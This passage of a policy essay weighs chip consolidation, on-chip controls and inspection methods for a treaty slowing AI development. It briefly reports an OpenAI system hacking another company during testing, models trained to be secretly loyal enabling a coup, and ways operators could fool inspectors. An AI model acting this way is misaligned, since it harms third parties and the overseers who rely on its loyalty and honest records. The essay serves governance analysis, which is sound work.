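Even then, it would do much less than on-chip governance requires. It covers chips sent abroad, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Exporters would need a way to track chips' location or monitor inventory, and the draft that Newsroom America describes would accept facility inspections or company declarations instead of timed signals. A company might therefore comply without adding any feature to its chips. Eastland's summary of the final version doesn't mention a licence that could stop a chip from running.

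Nvidia moved slightly ahead of Congress. On November 30, 2026, it announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software was optional when Tom's Hardware covered it in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. According to Martin, it now monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were three times as fast as an H100, together they would provide only 1.5% of the compute that existed at the end of 2025. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no penalty for refusing.

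A small program that the owner installs on each server sends Nvidia data on the chips' temperature, power use and faults. At least once a day, each chip also signs a report on its firmware, which Nvidia compares with what the firmware should be. Nvidia's technical introduction to the software describes these checks in some detail but does not describe a timed test of location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system does use communication delays, together with other server data, to estimate where a chip is.

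The program only reads data and cannot change the server's settings, so it cannot stop a chip. An owner who removed it would disappear from Nvidia's records, which might prompt a visit, but the chips would keep working. The program may be enough to catch careless smugglers, but it would do little to stop a government from hiding a training run.

### Chips that have already left the factory

New chip features do nothing about chips that people already own, but those chips' share of the world's AI compute shrinks quickly. If sales kept doubling every nine months, chips made before a new requirement took effect would make up half of that compute after nine months and about 6% after three years.

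In absolute terms, however, the older chips still add up to a lot of computing power. One percent of the compute that existed at the end of 2025, running at half its rated speed, could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 29 days.

Owners could retrofit some features through software. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, points to working prototypes of location verification on the H100 as evidence that little needs to change. Nvidia's commercial product, Fleet Intelligence, can monitor chips of the H100's generation, but Nvidia so far offers the signed firmware reports only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

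The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs, and regulators could in principle use them to measure training. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, though, and owners can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest kind of meter against a hostile owner. Petrie's off-switches are part of the chip's circuitry, so a software update cannot add them.

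Software retrofits also depend on cooperation, and owners of smuggled chips will not install them. An authority that wanted stronger control over old chips would have to find them and send people to each location, which is much of the work that consolidation would require.

### Tampering and keys

An owner with physical possession of a chip can attack it for months in a private laboratory, and defending against this is difficult. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a feature meant to protect sensitive programs even from the computer's owner, sometimes by observing side effects of its calculations and sometimes by inducing faults. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could pass location checks by putting the key in an ordinary computer near the right landmark, and could then take the chip anywhere.

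Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, since complete resistance to a determined state may be impossible. This is more realistic, but it still requires inspections. A regulator would notice if a flexHEG had erased its keys, because it could no longer sign anything. But a broken chip also stops signing, so the regulator would have to send an inspector to find out which had happened. At a declared site, cameras and guards would make long attacks much harder, so a less secure enclosure might be good enough. On-chip mechanisms that are too weak to replace consolidation could still make consolidated sites easier to monitor.

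Better engineering would not settle who should control the licences. Whoever can renew them can also switch off another country's AI industry, and few governments would give that power to Washington or Nvidia. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that anyone could audit it, and letting a group of states set the rules jointly. They also consider guaranteeing permanent permission for certain uses.

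If joint control requires every member to approve a renewal, any member can shut down everyone's chips by refusing, while majority voting lets a coalition shut down the minority's chips. Ansari rates joint cryptographic approval of training runs as speculative, partly because nobody has worked out what should happen when a government fails to respond.

The licensing authority's signing key could also leak, and anyone who obtained it could issue unlimited licences. If chip makers had built the matching public key permanently into the circuitry, the only fix would be to replace the chips.

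### Consolidation as a temporary measure

Scher and colleagues accept that better chips could eventually make consolidation unnecessary, so they disagree with supporters of on-chip monitoring mainly about timing and about how hostile chip owners will be. Existing tools are already useful for catching smugglers, but nothing available in December 2026 is adequate for a treaty whose members might cheat with all the resources of a state. Supporters of on-chip monitoring have no substitute to offer until adequate tools exist.

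If moving small clusters took about two years and robust mechanisms became widespread in five and a half to eight, full consolidation would be needed for roughly three and a half to six years. That is long enough to matter if the danger is as close as MIRI believes, but expensive new buildings for old chips may be poor value over so short a period. An agreement could include a test for ending consolidation, such as independent teams from several countries failing to defeat the mechanisms in new chips, and could require chip makers to start building them in at once. Without such a test, the authorities that control the sites would have little reason to give them up.

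A rule that sent new chips straight to declared sites might cover most of the world's AI compute within a year or two, at much lower cost than relocating old chips. If sales kept growing at the recent rate, the chips that exist today would hold only about a sixth of the world's AI compute after two years, which is about when the last of them would finish moving. A treaty that halted AI development would slow sales, so the real share would be higher, but new chips might still make up most of the total. The old clusters would still need monitoring, but governments could start with the largest and leave more of the small ones where they are.

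## The case for spreading computing power widely

Declared sites and chips that need a licence to run both require somebody to be in charge of them. Some critics object to both for that reason. They regard power over AI as one of the main dangers and think it is safest when it is spread widely.

Spreading computing power widely can mean dividing it among many buildings, owners or countries, or letting many people run a capable model. Most of the arguments for it are about owners and countries. Consolidation mainly changes the number of buildings and who supervises them, so some well-known objections to centralised AI only partly apply to it.

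### Capturing the sites

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, gives a careful account of the political danger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper is about whether Western countries should merge their attempts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

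A single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors, and it would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would also be less independent of the US government, because a president has limited attention and could give all of it to one project.

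In the worst case, this could end in a coup. The project's leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves, or somebody could train those systems to be secretly loyal to one person, and few outsiders could detect it. People who seize power normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI that could do their work would remove much of that check.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. A single project would reduce the pressure on Western companies to race each other at the expense of safety, but it might provoke China to speed up.

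The argument applies directly to the joint project that Belfield proposes, but less well to the MIRI draft, which would ban new frontier training and let people keep using existing models. While the ban held, nobody would have exclusive access to a better model. The danger is that a government could expel the inspectors and restart training, and it would then have no competition because everyone else had obeyed the ban.

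Having fewer sites also makes computing power easier to seize by force, but perhaps not by much. Soldiers who occupied the five largest sites today would hold about 12% of the world's AI compute, and they would still need engineers, electricity and copies of the models. The MIRI draft would relocate only a minority of chips, so it would probably not raise that share much. A would-be dictator might find other parts of the plan more useful: an up-to-date register of every significant cluster, official staff at the sites, and legal authority to shut them down. Remote licences would give similar power to whoever holds the signing key.

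### The American shutdown order of June 2026

The United States has already used something like an off switch without needing to control any data centres. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

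Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's account that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that other public models shared it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models, and was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The order may have been a genuine security measure, a punishment, or both. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

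The order is good evidence that a government will cut off access to AI models at short notice and on disputed facts. It does little to support the case against concentrated sites, because one letter to one company was enough to cut off access, however many buildings its models ran in. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses using the models through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Having several developers did help, because customers could switch to competing models, which the order did not cover.

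Declared sites would make a shutdown order harder to resist. A company can refuse an order it considers unlawful and fight it in court, but officials who control the breakers can cut the power without the company's cooperation. A consolidation plan therefore needs rules on who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. Requiring a court hearing beforehand would be impractical, because a large site can complete a prohibited training run in a day or less. A prompt hearing afterwards, with compensation for mistakes, would protect owners with less risk to safety.

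Congress may create a broader power anyway. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after an OpenAI system hacked another company during testing.

### Private ownership and joint control

One reply to these worries is that private ownership can continue under inspection, as it does for banks and many nuclear power stations. This is a good answer to the charge that declared sites would put all AI under one owner, because rival firms could keep their own sites, or share one, and still compete for customers. It is a much weaker answer to the fear that someone could take control of the off switch, because chips are of little use to a company that cannot turn them on.

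Supporters of consolidation can also point out that five companies already own 71% of the world's AI compute, so rejecting declared sites would not put it in many hands. But five competitors who can expose each other's misconduct are a better safeguard than a single authority. Forethought argues that formal checks on a single project would be less robust than competition, because they would be policies that a later government could drop. The existing concentration is a reason to regulate the large owners, but it does not show that a single authority over all of them would be safe.

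Joint control by several states would be a stronger safeguard. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who seized an American site would have to expel or deceive the foreign inspectors, which is harder than acting unobserved. This partly addresses the concern that too few outsiders would be able to expose misconduct, although inspectors who check only for illegal training would not notice a secretly loyal model.

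Some proposals would have governments develop AI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. One possible model is Intelsat, the US-led consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Following that model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure. Forethought has also discussed membership and voting rules that might make a US-led coalition workable. But the US government might refuse to join under rules strict enough to constrain it, and the rules it would accept might give other members little influence.

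Voting rules also do not change who has physical control. The host country's police and army can reach a site long before anyone else, so joint control mostly gives other governments early warning and grounds to retaliate. Brazil and Kenya cannot credibly threaten the United States or China the way those two can threaten each other. Citizens have little protection if the American and Chinese governments agree on something harmful. Joint control makes it harder for one state to seize the system, but it leaves most of the world dependent on the states that share control.

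### Countries that rely on other countries' computers

Governments use the term "compute sovereignty" for control over the computing power their countries depend on. Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities divide it into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. A country can have a lot of AI compute on its territory while foreign companies own the data centres and supply the chips.

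The number of countries with computing power depends heavily on the definition. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) found 775 existing or planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. That count includes ordinary data centres and supercomputers, so it greatly overstates how many countries could do much with AI. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a stricter division, based on a census of AI chips in public clouds. A small "Compute North" has enough to develop AI, a "Compute South" can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" has no meaningful AI compute. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI.

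Building more data centres abroad would not necessarily give their host countries control. Richardson and colleagues recorded who operates the projects in their sample and used investment as a rough proxy for computing capacity.

| Operator of non-US projects | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
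| Domestic operator in another country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The figures probably understate China's role because Chinese projects publish less, but in these figures American companies ran about half of the investment that other countries had attracted. International law lets a government claim authority over activity on its territory and over its own companies' conduct abroad. An American company that operates a data centre in Europe may therefore have to answer to two governments.

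The June order made this dependence a political issue. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Newsday (2026) reported from the G7 summit that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had warned that American firms could lose value if they abruptly cut off access. Governments had already started to build. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, counts more national AI infrastructure projects announced in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

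A French or Canadian data centre running Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would still have lost access to them on June 12, along with everyone else. To keep going, a country needs a copy of a model as well as chips and skilled staff. Most of the new projects also still depend on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report from the CNAS index that about 70% have a foreign partner, and that in four out of five of those cases the partner is American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024, yet it still uses American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China.

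Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country could train frontier models independently. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a country would have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. They think a country could realistically run existing models instead, on domestically controlled machines, for government and essential services. That would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

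Consolidation is compatible with this smaller ambition. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $30 million buys nearly 1,000 chips, before the cost of buildings and power. That far exceeds MIRI's 16-chip limit, so inspectors would have to monitor the cluster, but it could stay in the country. A small state might have to merge its university, government and company clusters into one national site, but it would still have computers on its own soil and could choose which existing models to run on them.

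But the country would not control the decision to shut the site down. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and could still deny the service in a crisis after it stopped doing so in 2000. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China invested in their own systems. An AI agreement run from Washington and Beijing could provoke the same reaction, except that governments would have to hide their alternatives from inspectors. Giving more countries a vote on shutdowns would therefore help enforcement, though it would slow decisions.

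### Whether restriction makes society brittle

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. They are more concerned about what happens when such restrictions fail than about who holds power. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and worry more about people misusing it than about a superintelligence escaping control.

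Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on who can build capable models to erode, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. In the meantime, they argue, governments that rely on the limits will neglect other defences, so a stolen model or a new rival developer will do more damage than it would have in a society that had prepared. Restriction also leaves everyone using the same few models, so one flaw could affect thousands of products. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

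They would rather build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. That includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and money for schools, hospitals and power grid operators to find security flaws. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), describes nonproliferation as relying on a single chokepoint, which a breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat.

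The warning about erosion applies directly to consolidation, and is why MIRI proposes banning research into more efficient training. The comparison with Windows applies much less, because a hundred different models can run in one data centre, and a law about where chips are kept need not reduce the number of models or the number of companies making them.

The claim that restriction crowds out other defences is harder to accept, because a government can inspect data centres and pay for hospital security at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the US government has done little to build resilience, and they blame its general difficulty in making policy. American restrictions on AI have been fairly light so far, so they are unlikely to be the main obstacle to resilience.

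The larger disagreement is about which disaster to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that controlling a superintelligence would require central power over AI, while defence against ordinary misuse often means making AI widely available. They call this tension inescapable. Resilience helps only if people survive the initial disaster, and MIRI fears one that would kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that probability estimates for such an event have no sound basis, and that governments should prefer policies that remain useful even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

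By that standard, early warning and better security do well under both views, but releasing powerful models openly does not. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend caution and a readiness to change course, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A government can at least repeal an inspection law, although governments don't often give up powers of this kind.

### Wide access and dangerous uses

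The evidence that wide access spreads dangerous capabilities is now fairly strong. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese "open-weight" model, meaning one whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the results, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to penetrate, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

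Keeping a model behind a company's service does not prevent misuse. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. But Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using its service, whereas nobody can monitor attackers this way when they run an open-weight model on their own machines.

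Defenders benefit from capable models too. In July 2025, an AI agent built by Google found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in time for its maintainers to fix it before attackers could use it. A year later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They proposed spreading models rather than computing power. Microsoft and Meta are among the five largest owners of AI compute, and open-weight models would not change that.

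To defend itself, a hospital needs secure software, competent staff and reliable access to a good model. A distant data centre can provide that access, so the hospital has little use for AI chips on site unless it fears that somebody will cut it off. After June 2026, that fear is reasonable for a foreign hospital, but a national data centre under domestic control would remove most of it.

People who want to run the largest open-weight models entirely on their own would lose more under the MIRI draft. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up:

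2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

The draft limits memory as well as speed, and sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes. Without heavier compression, which tends to make a model less accurate, an owner could run Kimi K3 only at a declared site. Smaller models would still fit on unmonitored machines. Whether this restriction is good or bad depends on what people would do with the larger models.

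Some developers want to make large sites unnecessary. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, argue that whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier, which leaves independent developers dependent on scarce capital and privileged infrastructure. Their company, Spheroid Labs, wants many small participants, including people with consumer graphics cards, to train a model together without any of them holding all of it. This would weaken the power of a few owners more than moving chips between buildings could. But a network with no central site would also leave inspectors with no site to visit and nobody to receive a shutdown order. Spheroid has not gone that far yet. In its main shared training test, a coordinator combined the participants' work, and whoever ran such a coordinator could exclude a participant or stop the run.

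## What inspectors can learn inside a declared site

Inspectors visiting a declared site can't tell by looking whether a rack of chips is training a prohibited model or answering chatbot questions. Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used neutron detectors to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted Soviet missile with an identical first stage. AI models give no comparable outward sign of what they will do, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). Inspectors would need records of what the chips did and a way to check them.

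What inspectors need to check depends on the rule. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds prototype inspection equipment, gives three examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* of claims an operator might have to prove: that a cluster is doing only inference, that it is running a particular model which has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data. The MIRI draft would involve all three kinds of claim. A rule about use, such as a ban on helping customers commit fraud, would be even harder to check, because an operator could break it with an approved model.

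### Counting chips and measuring power

The easiest check is to count the chips. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in the racks with the operator's register and the chip makers' sales records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests using satellite images and electricity consumption as a further check on the totals.

Inspectors can use a count of a site's chips to calculate the most computing it could have done, but this is informative only at small sites. Running at half their rated speed, 300 H100s would need 39 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for a whole training run. Ten thousand would need little more than a day, so inspectors cannot rule out a violation at a site of that size from a count alone.

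Power measurements give a rough idea of what the chips were doing. In training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so their power use tends to rise and fall in step. During inference, power use follows customers' requests. Janet Egan of CNAS says in a Center for Humane Technology podcast, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, that early research can begin to tell training from inference by signals such as power use and running time, without looking at the data. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* reports that an AI "inspector agent" has also classified models by size from such readings.

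An operator who knows what inspectors measure can try to manipulate the readings, for instance by running pointless calculations to smooth out power use. Training and inference also overlap. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the parameters, and the attempts themselves are inference. Power readings can help inspectors choose which sites to examine more closely, but they are too weak as evidence to clear a site of suspicion.

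### Recording what goes in and out

Inspectors could learn more by recording the data that passes between the chips and the outside world. In a 2026 working paper written at MIRI, Cankaya sets out a detailed design for this and asks experts to find mistakes in it. He plans for the worst case, in which the operator and its government want to cheat, the inspectors' government wants to steal the operator's models, and both sides have some of the best hackers in the world.

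The main device is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. On an optical link, a splitter made of fused glass fibres can do the copying, and either side can examine it for tampering under a microscope. The process would work like this:

1. A customer's request enters a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the answer leaves by the same cable. The group has no other connection to the outside.
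2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a "hash", a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can recalculate its hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash or, in practice, find other data with the same one.
3. The hashes go to the inspectors and the operator together. The operator recalculates them to make sure that the tap is sending out nothing else.
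4. The operator keeps the data and a list of what each stretch of traffic was.
5. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers at the site, which check it.

The inspectors already hold the hashes, so the operator cannot rewrite a record after learning that they want to examine it. The inspectors never see the traffic itself.

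Cankaya's design does not require either side to trust the other's chips. He thinks the field should largely give up on designing a processor that two rival states could both trust. He writes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build shared electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. On-chip mechanisms could supply some of the same records, but his design does not depend on them.

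The taps have to keep up with very fast links. In Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server with 32 processor cores could hash a 400-gigabit link at full speed when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but it fell behind on small packets. A specialised network card, which would take up less room, reached only about 162 gigabits a second. The newest data-centre links are four times as fast as the one tested, and putting a server on every link would take up a lot of space. Amodo plans to try reprogrammable chips instead.

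Training is harder to record than inference because chips in a training cluster exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. Inspectors would have to either treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or tap the fastest links inside it and record only random samples. Cankaya recommends starting with the slower links to the outside, which carry the text that goes into and out of a model.

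### Re-running a random sample

The sealed computers repeat a piece of work the operator says it did and compare the results, a method known as recomputation. Cankaya wants at least three separate sets of machines: one the operator trusts, one the inspectors trust and one from a third party. No verdict leaves the room unless all the sets agree. The fast chips that repeat the calculation receive its inputs but not the operator's answer, so a compromised chip could not just copy it.

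If an approved model produced an output, the same model with the same input should produce it again. In practice, two such runs can differ slightly because chips round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The operator therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model and software, how it divided the work, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya argues that other hardware can then reproduce the arithmetic exactly. He has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

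Repeating everything would require something like a second data centre, so inspectors would check only a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the recorded segments break the rule, and inspectors re-run *n* segments chosen at random. The probability of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of segments break the rule and inspectors re-run 300, this becomes:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

Each pick has a 99% chance of missing, but the chance that all 300 miss is about 5%. The table gives the probability of catching at least one violation for other combinations.

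| Segments re-run | 1% break the rule | 0.1% break the rule | 0.01% break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Inspectors need no more checks at a large site than at a small one to catch a run that uses a given share of the computing, but a tiny share of a huge site is still a lot of computing. At half speed, Colossus 2 would perform about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.026% of that. Inspectors would have about an 8% chance of catching it with 300 checks, and would need around 11,300 for a 95% chance. That many may be feasible if the segments are short, since Cankaya envisions an automated system that screens millions of workloads a day. But a few hundred checks a month would not enforce a limit as low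 as MIRI's at the largest sites.

These figures also depend on some demanding assumptions. Above all, the records must be complete, and the operator must have fixed them before the inspectors choose which segments to check. Sampling cannot find a prohibited run that left no record. The operator must also be unable to predict which segments the inspectors will choose. Finally, the segments must contain similar amounts of computing, or an operator could fit a prohibited run into a few very large ones, although inspectors could counter this by sampling large segments more often.

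The formula also holds only if a check always recognises a violation. If checks recognised violations only half the time, 300 of them would have a 78% chance of exposing a 1% violation rate. Recomputation should reliably show whether an approved model produced an output. It helps much less with rules about use, where a person or another AI system has to judge what a conversation was for.

Honest operators will fail some checks too, perhaps because of a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. If one honest segment in a thousand failed to match, 11,300 checks a month at a single site would produce about 11 false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but that cheating could go undetected if they dismissed faults too readily. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate faults, but he does not propose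 a procedure. Any procedure would probably require the operator to disclose more, so agreeing on one is as much a diplomatic problem as a technical one.

### Finding work that nobody recorded

An operator who wants to run a hidden model must keep its parameters in some machine's memory. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to show that nothing is hidden there. The operator fills the memory with numbers the inspectors specify. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at randomly chosen locations, to be returned within a very short time limit. If the operator had reserved part of the memory for something else, some of the numbers would be missing.

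Sending enough numbers to fill a whole rack would take two or three hours, so Amodo has the machine calculate them from a short starting code. The operator could then cheat by leaving a number out and calculating it only when the inspectors asked for it. To prevent this, Amodo makes each number depend on a long chain of others. In Amodo's test, recovering a missing number took at least 65,536 steps of calculation, but the server's main processor could do only about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for a reply.

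Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, based on tests on older H200 chips, a version of the H100 with more memory. That excludes the disks, which are much slower to wipe and could bring the total to more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of the machine's working time without the disks and 14% with them. Amodo is considering data-centre designs that keep disks away from the chips. Inspectors would also have to wipe connected machines simultaneously, or the operator could move a hidden model from one to another.

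After a wipe, the operator could bring in a hidden model only through the taps, by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and deliberate interference could keep these radio and power-line channels below about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, bringing in the 1,400 gigabytes of Kimi K3 would take 355 years. A password would still get out in a moment, so these defences are much less effective at protecting secrets than at blocking hidden models.

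Wipes are the best way so far to avoid having to assume that the records are complete. They work only if the inspectors know about every machine and cable in the building, so Cankaya makes physical security a condition of his whole design.

### Proofs that need no sealed room

Cankaya's fallback for the sealed computers is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model generated a particular reply. A customer or inspector can check the proof in about 17 seconds on ordinary processors.

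Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead of producing the proof at about 72 times the computing needed for ordinary inference per chip. Sampling would reduce this overhead. If an operator had to prove one request in 10,000, the extra computing would be roughly 0.7%, within Cankaya's target of keeping the cost of verification below 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware.

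A more awkward problem is that FlashProve works on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, unlike ordinary inference. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from conventional inference fully matched the choices of the whole-number version. A company would have to serve customers the whole-number version or settle for looser checks. Even a perfect proof covers only one reply and does not show what other chips in the building were doing.

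Businesses and their customers have their own reasons to want proof of which version of a model is running. Customers want to know that they are getting the model they pay for, and companies want to detect tampering by their own staff. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, describes such proof as both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. These methods may therefore improve even without a treaty.

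### Pilots in 2026

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Its statistical test allows for small rounding differences, so the operator doesn't have to reproduce every calculation exactly. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's account of the two projects gives no results from either. Lucid's may prove more informative, since a device that works well with a cooperative operator could be useless against a hostile state.

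On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta called for more work of this kind in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. AI Frontiers reports that both companies officially endorsed the message.

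In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a plan that includes developing verification technology faster. They are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they want governments to have the option.

The tools are not ready to enforce a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down until better tools allow them to reopen. The MIRI draft takes the same approach. Cankaya's list of unfinished work supports the blogger's conclusion. For example, nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant filter that would remove hidden messages from network traffic, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that inspectors can tell one server's memory from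 its neighbour's by timing the replies.

### Assurance and secrecy

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. More inspections would have given more assurance, but also more opportunities for espionage. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

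In AI inspections, verification conflicts with secrecy. To find out whether a training run stayed within a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they were doing. The answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading company trains its models. Even a series of very brief certificates that training runs complied with the rules could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and future AI systems may be able to infer much more from the same records.

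Engineers can sometimes give inspectors the answer they need without exposing the secrets around it. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors X-rayed rail cars as they left Soviet missile factories. Tim Fist says in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that the scanner showed a missile's diameter, which was enough to identify a banned type, without showing the sensitive parts of its design. Cankaya's sealed computers have a similar purpose. If a sample passes, they might release only the hashes that the inspectors asked about.

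A machine that measures one diameter is much easier to build than one that can judge thousands of different computing jobs under rules that may change every year. Cankaya's computers have to run complicated software, which gives attackers more potential flaws to exploit. According to War on the Rocks, it is an open question whether this kind of separation can work against a hostile state.

AI Frontiers proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. The inspectors could also question employees and inspect the data centres. AI Frontiers would accept the resulting loss of secrecy. The arrangement needs no new technology, and it would let inspectors learn things that a network tap can't reveal, such as whether a team is trying to automate AI research.

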